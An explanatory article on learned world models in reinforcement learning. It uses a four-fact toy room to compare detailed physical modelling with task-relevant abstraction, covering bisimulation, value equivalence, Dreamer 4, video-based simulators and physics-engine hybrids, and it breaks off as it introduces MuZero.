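# Task-relevant abstraction and physical fidelity in learned world models

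## World models and the choice of what to represent

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes, usually in response to an agent's actions. The agent can be a robot, a game-playing program or any other system that makes choices, and the environment is whatever those choices affect. The model takes a description of the current situation and a candidate action, and predicts what comes next.

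The idea of a world model predates machine learning. In 1943, Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Dyna combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory recounts in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026).

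No world model copies its entire environment. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives the example of a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which captures the aspects relevant to the weather forecast and leaves out the rest. Meteorologists choose those aspects deliberately, whereas the data and training objective determine what a learned model represents, often without anyone having decided what to keep. Researchers disagree about whether to base the selection on the statistics of the environment, the questions the learner will have to answer, or the physics itself.

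### What the predictions are for

The most direct use of a world model is planning. An agent runs several candidate sequences of actions through the model and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome.

An agent can also practice inside a world model. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes the usual cycle. An encoder compresses the current observation, such as a camera image, into an internal vector called the latent. The agent's decision rule picks an action, the learned dynamics produce the next latent, and the cycle repeats for as many steps as the designer wants. Oh calls the resulting sequence a rollout and uses "trajectory" for a sequence from the real environment. The agent then learns from rollouts much as it would from real events. This is most useful where real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, as in robotics and driving.

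The remaining use of a world model is to answer "what if" questions. Oh gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A viewer infers a pool below the edge of the picture and expects a splash a second later. The viewer can also work out what would happen if the pool were empty, although the picture doesn't show an empty pool.

Oh adds an argument for learning a model instead of only learning what to do. An agent that learns only a decision rule has to learn it again for each new task, whereas a model of how the environment works can be reused when the designer changes the goal. This argument holds only if the model has kept whatever the new goal involves, and much of the later dispute is about that condition.

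### A room with four facts

We can define the terms with an example small enough to work through by hand. Four binary facts describe a room with a robot in it: the robot is on the left or right, the door is open or shut, the lamp is on or off, and the wallpaper is light or dark. The robot has three actions, which always work: cross the room, toggle the door, and toggle the lamp. The wallpaper never changes and affects nothing.

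A *state*, written $s$, is a full description of the environment at one moment, sufficient to predict what follows. In the room, a state lists all four facts, for example (left, shut, off, light), so there are $2^4 = 16$ states. An *action*, $a$, is one of the choices the agent can make. The *transition function*, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state and the action. Because the robot's actions never fail, every probability is 0 or 1, and a complete table of the transition function has 48 rows, one for each state and action pair.

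A *reward*, $r(s, a)$, is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *task* is a reward function or goal set for the learner in a given environment. The first task in the room gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the robot on the right and the door open, and 0 for every other step. In Zhu's notation, transitions depend on the environment, $e$, and rewards depend on the task, $g$. One room can therefore have any number of tasks without changing its transition function.

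A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that picks an action in each situation, possibly at random. Its *value function* is the total future reward expected from each state under that policy, with later rewards discounted:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, is 0.9 in this example. The best policy for the first task crosses the room if the robot is on the left, opens the door if it is shut, and then toggles the lamp forever, because that is the only action that changes neither the robot's position nor the door. When the robot is on the right and the door is open, the value is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. One action away, the value is 9, and two actions away it is 8.1. The sixteen states therefore have three distinct values, and neither the lamp nor the wallpaper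 affects a state's value.

A description is *Markov* if it lets us predict the future as well as the whole history would. The four facts together are Markov, but a single bit recording whether the robot is currently earning reward is not. Suppose the reward has just stopped and the robot is about to cross the room. Crossing will restore the reward if it stopped because the robot crossed to the left, but not if it stopped because the robot shut the door. The history shows which of these happened, but the single bit does not.

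Real agents usually receive only partial observations of the state. A robot with its back to a door, for example, cannot see whether the door is open. Such an agent has to build its description of the world from the history $h_t$ of its observations and actions. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) defines the latent as $z_t = \phi(h_t)$ and the world model as $p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, with learned parameters $\theta$. The model receives the history only through $\phi$, so it cannot use any information that $\phi$ discards.

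### One name for several things

The term "world model" has no agreed meaning. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from World Labs, the company of computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, notes that people use it for a video generator that draws physically impossible flames, a language model that generates a playable game on the fly, and a physics engine that simulates combustion. The essay sorts these systems by what they output. Renderers produce observations, typically pixels for people to view. Simulators produce states, with geometry and physics that a program can compute on. Planners produce actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that this classification leaves the internal model undefined, since one internal model could in principle produce all three kinds of output.

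Because of this confusion, two papers can both report strong progress and still be impossible to compare, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out. A vision researcher may judge a model by how real its frames look, and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task. The survey *World Models* (2026) proposes separate names for the two kinds of model. Predictive world models forecast future states from actions and support decisions, while generative world simulators produce realistic sensory data and may offer no means of control.

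Other uses of the term do not follow that division. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who means a persistent, updatable record of the entities in some part of the world, which is closer to an inventory than a forecast. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) extends the term to simulations of mental, social and evolutionary worlds. Oh distinguishes explicit models, which have a dynamics function that one can run forward, from implicit ones, in which predictive regularities are encoded somewhere inside a larger network.

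Here a world model is a learned predictor of what the environment will do next, usually given the learner's action. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a similar definition that counts any approximation of the environment's transition function. Under the definition used here, a video generator qualifies to the extent that it predicts the environment, regardless of how its images look. A hand-written physics engine does not qualify, because it isn't learned. The definition deliberately leaves open which variables the model predicts.

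### Merging states

An *abstraction* is a mapping $\phi$ that merges distinct states. If $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, any model built on $\phi$ makes the same predictions for both. The thesis *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies abstractions by the condition that any two merged states must satisfy. One such condition is that the states differ only in wallpaper. Another is that they give the same immediate reward, which permits the one-bit description that turned out not to be Markov.

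Even the room's sixteen states can be grouped in more than ten billion ways. If the designer must keep or drop each of the four facts whole, sixteen options remain, from keeping all four to keeping none. In a neural network, nobody specifies the grouping by hand. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats the network's latent as the abstraction and the layers after it as the value estimator, so on this view training determines the groups.

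An abstraction is *sufficient* for a stated set of questions when it keeps everything needed to answer them. The term is meaningless unless the questions are stated, and Kim's paper gives reasons to be strict about stating them. The exact belief state, which is the probability of each possible state given the history, is at one extreme. Combined with correct transition, observation and reward models, it is sufficient both for predicting observations and for computing the best achievable value under any reward defined on the hidden state. An abstraction that keeps less information may be sufficient for some questions but not others.

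A latent that predicts observations perfectly may still be useless for control. If the robot's camera shows only the lamp and the wallpaper, a latent that keeps only those two facts can predict every future image perfectly, but it lacks the other two facts, which the first task depends on. Similarly, a model that predicts recordings well may be wrong about what happens when the robot acts differently. Suppose a learner sees only recordings in which the robot always opens the door just after crossing to the right. It can predict these recordings well by treating the opening as a consequence of the crossing, but it will then be wrong about a robot that crosses and leaves the door alone. Kim's remedies for this second problem include causal assumptions and data that records actions.

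Each of the four facts about the room changes, if at all, only through its own action, regardless of the other three. Any subset of the facts is therefore Markov with respect to itself, and a model of any subset, even the wallpaper alone, can predict its own variables without error. So accuracy on the variables a model has kept is not enough alone to determine which variables to keep.

### Which of the four facts should the model keep?

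If storage, experience and computing time were free, the answer would be easy: keep all four, and ignore at decision time whatever turns out not to matter. None of them is free. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, note that decision makers usually find solutions faster when they treat groups of states as indistinguishable. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for an environment with states, actions, transitions and rewards of the kind described above.)

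Including the wallpaper color in the state doubles the transition table from 24 rows to 48, so a planner that sweeps through every state does twice the work. It also increases the data a robot needs. A robot that learns the table row by row in a room with light wallpaper never sees the states with dark wallpaper, so half its table stays blank. If it moves to an otherwise identical room with dark wallpaper, it has to learn from scratch that doors open. Adding twenty more irrelevant two-valued facts would raise the number of states from 16 to more than 16 million.

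A neural network generalizes across inputs instead of filling in a table row by row, and with varied enough data it can learn to ignore irrelevant details such as wallpaper. But its capacity is finite, and most of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* attributes most of the variation in video to viewpoint, lighting, texture, sensor noise and background clutter. In Kim's view, training a model to reproduce such detail can help where geometry matters, but does harm once it uses up capacity that the agent needs for choosing actions.

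In the room, merging states that differ only in wallpaper loses nothing that matters. Outside toy examples, though, two situations are seldom exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that an abstraction which merges only fully identical situations finds almost nothing to merge. A useful abstraction of a real environment therefore has to merge situations that are merely similar and accept some error.

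A harder problem is that the learner may not know what tasks it will face later. The lamp's setting is irrelevant to the first task. But if the second task is to leave the room dark, a model that omitted the lamp cannot represent the goal, and the robot has to return to the environment to learn what it could have recorded earlier. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* addresses a middle case, in which tasks are drawn from a probability distribution, and develops abstractions whose guarantees hold with respect to that distribution. A learner without such a distribution must guess which differences will matter for later tasks.

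The debate has four main positions on what a world model should keep. The first is to model the physical world in detail, which in the room example means keeping all four facts. The second is to keep only what the task needs, which in the example is the robot's position and the door. The third is to look for structure shared across tasks, which would mean keeping whatever the robot's actions can change, including the lamp, and dropping the wallpaper. The fourth is to build a simplified model for each problem as it comes up, using only the facts that problem involves.

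## The case for modelling the physical world in detail

On the first position, a model should keep all 16 states of the room, including the wallpaper. The main argument is that nobody knows which questions the learner will face later, so it may need any variable that was dropped. *Project Genie* contrasts Google's earlier agents for chess and Go with the systems the company now wants to build, which must "navigate the diversity of the real world". The rules of chess establish in advance that a piece's position matters and the grain of its wood doesn't, but nobody has written such rules for a kitchen.

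If an abstraction merges two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, no model built on it can represent a task that gives a reward of 1 in $s_1$ and 0 in every other state, because the model treats the two states as one. Every merger therefore rules out some task, and only a model that merges no states can represent every task. In the room, there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways to assign each state a reward of 0 or 1. A model without the wallpaper can represent only $2^8 = 256$ of them.

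This doesn't tell us how likely the lost tasks are. Most of the 65,536 are arbitrary lists of states that nobody would want, and a designer who is sure that wallpaper will never matter loses nothing by dropping it. The argument is stronger when designers can't be sure. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists commonsense rules for a household robot, such as not putting plastic on a stove and not leaving broken glass on the floor. If no training task depended on what objects are made of, a task-specific model could drop that information, and it would then fail to predict an accident with plastic on a stove.

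A detailed model can also serve many tasks. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* describes a test in which Google gave its SIMA agent a set of goals inside Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds from text prompts. Google said that Genie 3 was "not aware of the agent's goal" and simulated only what followed from the agent's actions. Google DeepMind (2024) had identified a shortage of rich, varied training environments as the traditional bottleneck for general agents. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* presents generated worlds as the solution, an "unlimited curriculum" for training.

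### Friction, mass and contact

Robotics supplies the most concrete reason for detail. Suppose a two-fingered gripper lifts a mug of mass $m$ by pressing on each side with force $N$. If $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between finger and mug, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, the mug stays in the gripper only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg.$$

A half-kilogram mug weighs 4.9 newtons. With $N = 5$ newtons and $\mu = 0.5$, friction can support 5 newtons, so the grip holds. If a smoother glaze lowers $\mu$ to 0.45, friction can support only 4.5 newtons, so the mug slips. A model that omits friction makes the same prediction for both mugs, so it is wrong about one of them.

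Such details matter more as robots take on finer work. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA and others are moving from simulations that teach robots to walk toward ones that teach them to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Cloth is even harder. In *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that a gripper's contact with cloth involves so much information that a concise verbal description leaves out most of what matters, which they see as a reason to predict video instead.

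### Learning from pixels and learning from rewards

The remaining argument is that predicting images gives a learner much more to train on than rewards do when rewards are rare. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), experienced players of the video game Minecraft need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. If the diamond is the only reward, a learner gets one informative number in that time. It also gets 24,000 images, each with 230,400 pixels at the resolution used in the paper. Neighboring pixels and successive frames mostly repeat each other, so the images contain less information than the pixel count suggests, but still far more than the reward.

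*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested which training signals matter most to the third version of Dreamer, an agent that learns inside its own world model. The researchers stopped either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping the agent's latent representation. They concluded that Dreamer depended mostly on the world model's task-independent objective, which includes image reconstruction. Dreamer was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons.

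The experiment is good evidence that rewards alone gave this agent too little to learn from. It is weaker evidence for pixel reconstruction in particular, because other training targets are dense too. For example, a model can learn by predicting its own future latent states without reconstructing images.

### Latent models trained by reconstruction

The current version, Dreamer 4, shows how reconstruction works in practice. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap first train a tokenizer, which has two parts. An encoder squeezes each video frame through a narrow bottleneck into a latent, and a decoder rebuilds the frame from it. The training loss is

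$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}}.$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The second uses a neural network to estimate how similar the two images would look to a person. Training also hides a random share of each image, up to about 90%, so the encoder has to infer the missing parts from the visible ones.

This loss forces the latent to keep whatever changes the image, roughly in proportion to how much of the image it changes, regardless of whether it matters for a task. If wallpaper fills most of the camera's view, omitting its color from the latent raises the loss a great deal, while omitting a small lamp in the corner barely raises it.

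The designers then freeze the tokenizer and train a second network to predict latents from earlier latents and actions. They mix the true latent $z_1$ with random noise $z_0$ and ask the network to recover the true one:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\,z_1, \qquad \hat{z}_1 = f_\theta(\tilde{z}, \tau, d, a).$$

The subscripts here mark noise and data, not time. The signal level $\tau$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean latent, $d$ is the size of the denoising step, and $a$ is the sequence of actions. To generate a new frame, the system starts from noise and applies the network four times. Starting from noise lets the model produce one of several possible futures rather than a blurred average of them.

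Next, the designers add task labels and train the same network to predict actions and rewards too. They block information from flowing from the task labels to the predicted images, so that an imagined future depends on the agent's actions, not its task. In the last phase, they freeze the shared network and improve only the policy and the value function, using reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, and the agent never plays the real game during training.

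Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Hafner and colleagues then tested it in the real game, in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in only seven (0.7%). No earlier agent had found a diamond after learning from recordings alone. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model pretrained on text and images with far more data and computing power, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

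Among agents trained only to imitate the recorded players, with no practice in imagination, the one that started from Dreamer's world model still beat the one that started from Gemma 3. Predicting video had evidently taught the network something useful for choosing actions. But the researchers didn't test a model of the same size trained without reconstruction, so we can't tell how much of the benefit required reconstructing pixels.

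A person also played inside the world model, attempting tasks such as building walls, riding boats and using furnaces, and completed 14 of 16. The figure for Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model, was 5, partly because once the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in large structures they hadn't built.

Even so, the researchers call their model "far from a full clone of the game". Items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves, and the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. If a model of the room had the same limit, a robot that turned its back on an open door for ten seconds might turn around to find it shut, because the model would no longer have any record of it. A model can reproduce the texture of the wallpaper faithfully and still lose track of whether the door is open, even when the task depends on it.

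### Video generators that respond to actions

A video generator makes the predicted image its product. Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as two functions in one:

$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t, I_t), \qquad V_{t+1} = R(S_{t+1}).$$

$F$ updates a hidden world state $S$ in response to an input $I$, such as an action, and $R$ renders that state as a video frame $V$. This division is conceptual. In practice, one network maps inputs to frames, and nobody can identify which part of it holds $S$.

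Training forces such a network to represent whatever helps it produce the right frames, which includes lighting, texture and the shapes of objects, but friction only indirectly. The two mugs may look identical until the gripper lifts them, so the network can learn the difference only from videos in which one slips, and only if something visible beforehand, such as the shine of the glaze, hints at it.

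In practice, a model that generates video can be used to test any robot policy that works from camera images. The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo, Google's video model, on robot recordings so that it takes the current image and a sequence of future robot poses and produces the matching video. They tiled the views of four cameras into one image, because an object hidden from one camera is often visible to another. In an eight-second test, the policy chooses its movements based on the generated images, and Veo generates what the cameras would see next. A person then judges whether the robot succeeded.

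The team compared these verdicts with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. Veo ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were consistently too low. The team also edited the starting images to add new objects, backgrounds and soft toys as distractions, then recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead.

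*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match for HF-WM, a world model designed to capture failures as well as successes. Across six policies and 540 evaluations, its predicted success rates correlated at 0.983 with the real ones. But HF-WM received each policy's whole action sequence along with the first image, whereas in the Veo tests the policy had to react to generated images. A recorded sequence can reveal the outcome, for example if the robot reaches down again after dropping something. The correlation is also based on only six points, one per policy.

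In both studies, the simulator tested policies that had been trained elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) instead turns the world model itself into a policy. The model handles text, images, video, sound and actions in one network. It encodes most actions as changes in position and rotation between consecutive frames, a format that works for robot arms, cars and moving cameras. Given one image and 16 robot actions, the larger version predicts the next 16 frames with about half the squared pixel error of Ctrl-World, an earlier model built for this purpose.

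NVIDIA then trained the smaller version to control a robot arm. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, it succeeded in 39.7% of attempts when the instructions were specific, against 28.1% for π0.5, a leading robot policy. A policy trained from an earlier version of the same network, which had not yet seen any action data, reached 30.2%. Most of the lead over π0.5 therefore came from training on actions from many kinds of robots, vehicles and cameras, and little from general video, which makes the result weaker evidence for detailed prediction than it first appears. The paper describes training robots inside Cosmos 3 as a long-term aim.

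Genie 4, which Google DeepMind released as a research preview in October 2026, is at a similar stage. In one demonstration, a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, plans a task and passes the steps as captions to Genie 4, which generates video of a robot carrying them out. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* calls this an "infinite playground for robotics simulations", but it gives no success rate for a real robot and lists worlds where agents learn new skills as a future application. Sessions last around a minute, and objects can drift or change as a simulation runs. Of these current systems, only Dreamer 4 has produced an agent that learned its skills inside the model and then used them outside it, and that was in a video game.

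### Physics engines and hybrids

Engineers who use a conventional physics engine list the objects in a scene and give each one a shape, mass and friction coefficient. The engine represents exactly what they have listed and computes forces and contacts at every step. Conventional engines set the standard that learned simulators have to meet.

Mei and colleagues explain that physics engines simplify physical laws to keep the computation manageable, which makes them unreliable for cloth and other soft objects. These simplifications contribute to the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a robot trained in simulation works in the real world. Matching a simulator's images to a real camera's can also take months of expert work, according to the Gemini Robotics Team.

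*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that built world models and found only six whose models let a user look up an object's state or a physical parameter while the simulation runs. An engineer can read from a physics engine how hard a gripper is pressing on a mug, but usually has to judge this from the picture when using a video generator.

Hybrid systems try to get the benefits of both. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two models that NVIDIA released in November 2026. With Sim-Transfer, a conventional engine computes contacts, distances to surfaces and object outlines, and a neural network turns these into realistic camera images. Sim-Bimanual has no engine and predicts the images directly from 59 joint values. O'Shei considers the hybrid far more reliable for testing robot policies, because small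 physical errors in pure video prediction build up from frame to frame until a grip turns into visual noise. This is one developer's judgment, not a measurement, but it agrees with the drift that Google DeepMind reports for Genie 4.

Google DeepMind's research director Tejas Kulkarni predicted a different combination of systems, with more "hybrid world models" in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie uses them to simulate the world at several levels of abstraction, according to 喻 (2026) in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*.

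In the room, a hybrid like Sim-Transfer would use the engine for the robot, door and lamp, and the network for the look of the wallpaper. Engineers must then decide again which variables the engine needs. If they leave out the second mug's smoother glaze, even a photorealistic picture will show the gripper holding the mug when it would really slip.

### What the detail costs

Kim's objection about wasted capacity is strongest when the irrelevant detail is also impossible to predict. If the room has a window with a tree outside, the positions of the leaves affect many pixels, so a tokenizer trained by reconstruction has to store them. The dynamics model must then predict how the leaves will move, although the wind makes this largely random and the robot doesn't need to know it. Earlier versions of Dreamer performed worse when researchers put irrelevant moving images in the background.

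Modelling each frame in more detail took more computing in Dreamer 4. Hafner and colleagues tested 64, 128 and 256 latent units per frame. Going from 64 to 256 cut a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video from 91 to 57, but it more than tripled the time per training step, from 0.5 to 1.7 seconds, and slowed generation from 28.9 to 21.4 frames per second. The largest setting could still run the game in real time on a single processor.

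Supporters of detailed modelling reply that its demands are manageable at scale. Ordinary video is abundant, and a model can learn from it without recorded rewards or actions. In a further experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 of them. On one measure of image accuracy, the model improved 85% as much as it would have with all the actions, and on another it improved just as much.

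Their other reply is that apparently irrelevant detail can prove useful later. Minecraft has two regions, the Nether and the End, that look nothing like its ordinary landscape. The researchers trained Dreamer 4 on video of all three but supplied actions only for the ordinary landscape, where footage of lava and black towers is no help. When the model then predicted the results of actions in the other two regions, its image accuracy improved by 76% as much as it would have with actions for all three. A model trained without video of the Nether predicted it poorly.

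This result is stronger evidence for keeping a wide range of experience than for keeping every detail of each frame. The researchers also measured it in pixels rather than tasks completed, so a model could score well and still break physical laws, or miss the small difference in friction that makes a mug slip.

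## The case for keeping only what the task needs

A pixel loss can favor details irrelevant to the task, such as wallpaper, over ones that matter, such as a door. Supporters of task-relevant abstraction therefore conclude that a model should keep only what the task needs. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Atari game Pong. An Atari frame contains 33,600 pixel values, but a Pong player needs only the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles.

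Acting on this idea takes a precise test of what a task requires, and then a way to train a network that meets it.

### Merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation is one such test. It sorts states into classes, and Givan and colleagues set out its standard form for reinforcement learning in 2003. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ may share a class only if, for every action $a$ and every class $G$,

$$r(s_1,a)=r(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in G}p(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in G}p(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

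In words, every action must earn the same immediate reward in both states and have the same chance of leading to each class, though the particular states it reaches within a class may differ. Because the classes appear in their own definition, we can't check a pair of states in isolation. We have to sort all the states into classes and then check that the sorting is consistent.

For the first task in the room, which pays 1 for each step that begins with the robot on the right and the door open, we can try sorting the sixteen states by robot position and door. This gives four classes of four states each:

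| Class | Reward | After crossing | After toggling the door | After toggling the lamp | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, shut | 0 | right, shut | left, open | left, shut | 8.1 |
| left, open | 0 | right, open | left, shut | left, open | 9 |
| right, shut | 0 | left, shut | right, open | right, shut | 9 |
| right, open | 1 | left, open | right, shut | right, open | 10 |

The entries in each row hold for all four states in the class, whatever their lamp and wallpaper, so the sorting is a bisimulation. The reduced model omits lamp and wallpaper and has 12 transitions instead of 48.

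Keeping all sixteen states apart would also satisfy the definition, so the useful bisimulation is the one with the fewest classes. Here it has four classes, although there are only three distinct values. The classes (left, open) and (right, shut) both have a value of 9, but crossing leads to the reward from the first and away from it from the second. A model that merged them could not be used to decide whether the robot should cross or open the door.

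Bisimulation can also remove unpredictable details. Gelada and colleagues give the example of the game Asteroids, where the asteroids' colors vary at random without affecting play. Two frames that differ only in those colors belong to the same class, as do two views of the room that differ only in the leaves outside its window.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* describes Li, Walsh and Littman's comparison of five conditions for merging states. The strictest corresponds to bisimulation. The second requires only that merged states agree on the value of each action under every policy, the third on the value of each action under the best policy, and the fourth on the best action and its value. These four all preserve the best policy. The fifth and loosest requires only that merged states share a best action, and it doesn't always preserve the best policy. In the room, it allows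 three classes, because crossing is a best action from the left whether or not the door is open. But a model with those three classes can't predict whether the robot will find a reward on the other side.

Exact agreement is rare outside toy examples, so researchers also use a graded version, the bisimulation metric, which assigns a distance to each pair of states:

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\big|r(s_1,a)-r(s_2,a)\big|+\gamma\,W_d\big(p(\cdot\mid s_1,a),\,p(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big].$$

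$W_d$ is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one next-state distribution into the other. In the room, each action has one certain outcome, so $W_d$ is the distance between the two next states. States that differ only in the lamp or wallpaper are at distance 0.

The optimal values of two states differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, where $d$ is the distance between them under the metric. This bound can be loose because the metric compares states on the action where they differ most, even if no sensible policy would choose that action. For example, crossing takes the robot from (left, open) to the rewarding class and from (right, shut) to the class farthest from it, so the distance between the two starting classes is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. The bound therefore allows a gap of 9 between their optimal values, although the actual gap is zero.

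Computing the metric for a large environment is too expensive, so Gelada and colleagues train a network with a similar aim. An encoder maps each state to a latent, and the training penalizes the error in the predicted reward, $L_R$, and the distance between the predicted next latent and the latent of the real next state, $L_P$. If these are the largest errors over all states and actions, the model's estimate of an action's value is wrong by at most

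$$\frac{L_R+\gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ measures how steeply values change between nearby latents. With $\gamma=0.9$, the denominator multiplies the errors by ten, because small mistakes accumulate over a long future. Adding these losses to an agent that learned Atari games without a model improved its performance considerably.

### Models that give the same values

Bisimulation determines which states to merge. A related idea, value equivalence, concerns how wrong a model's transitions may be without affecting the agent's plans. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that planners use to estimate values, the Bellman operator:

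$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

The operator takes a guess $v$ at the value of every state and returns an improved guess, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state, averaged over the policy's actions and the environment's responses. In the room, we can start with a guess of 0 for every state and apply the operator for the best policy. After one application, the rewarding states have a value of 1 and the others still have 0. After two, the rewarding states have 1.9 and those one action away have 0.9. Further applications bring the guesses closer to 10, 9 and 8.1.

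Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same operator with a learned model in place of the environment. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi}v=\mathcal{T}_{\pi}v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

The operator depends on transitions only through the average of $v(s')$, so transition errors that leave this average unchanged don't affect the result. For example, a model of the room might change the wallpaper's color at random on every step. If the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ ignore wallpaper, this model is value equivalent to the real room, even though it predicts the wallpaper no better than chance. The more policies and functions the sets contain, the fewer models are value equivalent.

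The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable. With enough data and capacity, this recovers the true transition function, which is value equivalent for any choice of policies and functions. Grimm and colleagues showed that when capacity is limited, maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model that the learner could represent.

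Their example has three states and two actions, $a$ and $b$. Each arrival in $s_1$ earns a reward of 1, and both actions lead from $s_2$ or $s_3$ back to $s_1$. An agent in $s_1$ should therefore choose the action that is more likely to keep it there. The learner's model has one parameter per action, $\theta$, and has to predict the next state with probabilities $\left(\tfrac{1-\theta}{2},\,\theta,\,\tfrac{1-\theta}{2}\right)$, so it always gives $s_1$ and $s_3$ equal odds. The probabilities of moving from $s_1$ to $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are then:

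| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value-equivalence fit | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood gets the probability of $s_2$ exactly right but halves the probability that matters, so a planner using this model picks $b$, the worse action. The value-equivalence fit leads the planner to pick $a$, even though $a$ never leads to $s_2$ in that model and does so 40% of the time in the environment.

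No value of $\theta$ reproduces the 0.6 exactly. If we change the true probabilities for $a$ to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, setting $\theta=0$ gives exactly the right values, so a value-equivalent model is available. Maximum likelihood still gives $\theta=0.5$, which puts the chance of staying in $s_1$ at 0.25 and leads the planner to choose $b$.

Grimm and colleagues then compared the two kinds of fitting in three standard test environments. Four Rooms is a maze with 68 states in which a tenth of moves go in the wrong direction. In Catch, which has 250 states, a paddle has to intercept a falling ball. In Cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They collected data with random actions, fitted models of limited capacity, computed a policy from each model and ran that policy in the real environment. In Four Rooms and Catch, they limited capacity by making the model route every prediction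 through a small number of intermediate groups of states. In Cart-pole, they restricted the layers of a neural network in a similar way.

Value-equivalence fitting gave better policies in Four Rooms and Catch at every capacity tested, and its advantage was largest when capacity was tightest. The comparison favored it in one respect, because the researchers fitted the models to true value functions of randomly generated policies, which a real learner would not have. They then repeated the comparison using only functions that the agent could produce for itself, including random neural networks in Cart-pole, and value-equivalence fitting still did better overall. These environments are very small, but the experiments isolate the effect of the training objective, which is hard to do in a large system.

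### How MuZero trains its model

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the rules of the game, which its designers supplied. MuZero learns a model to use in place of those rules.

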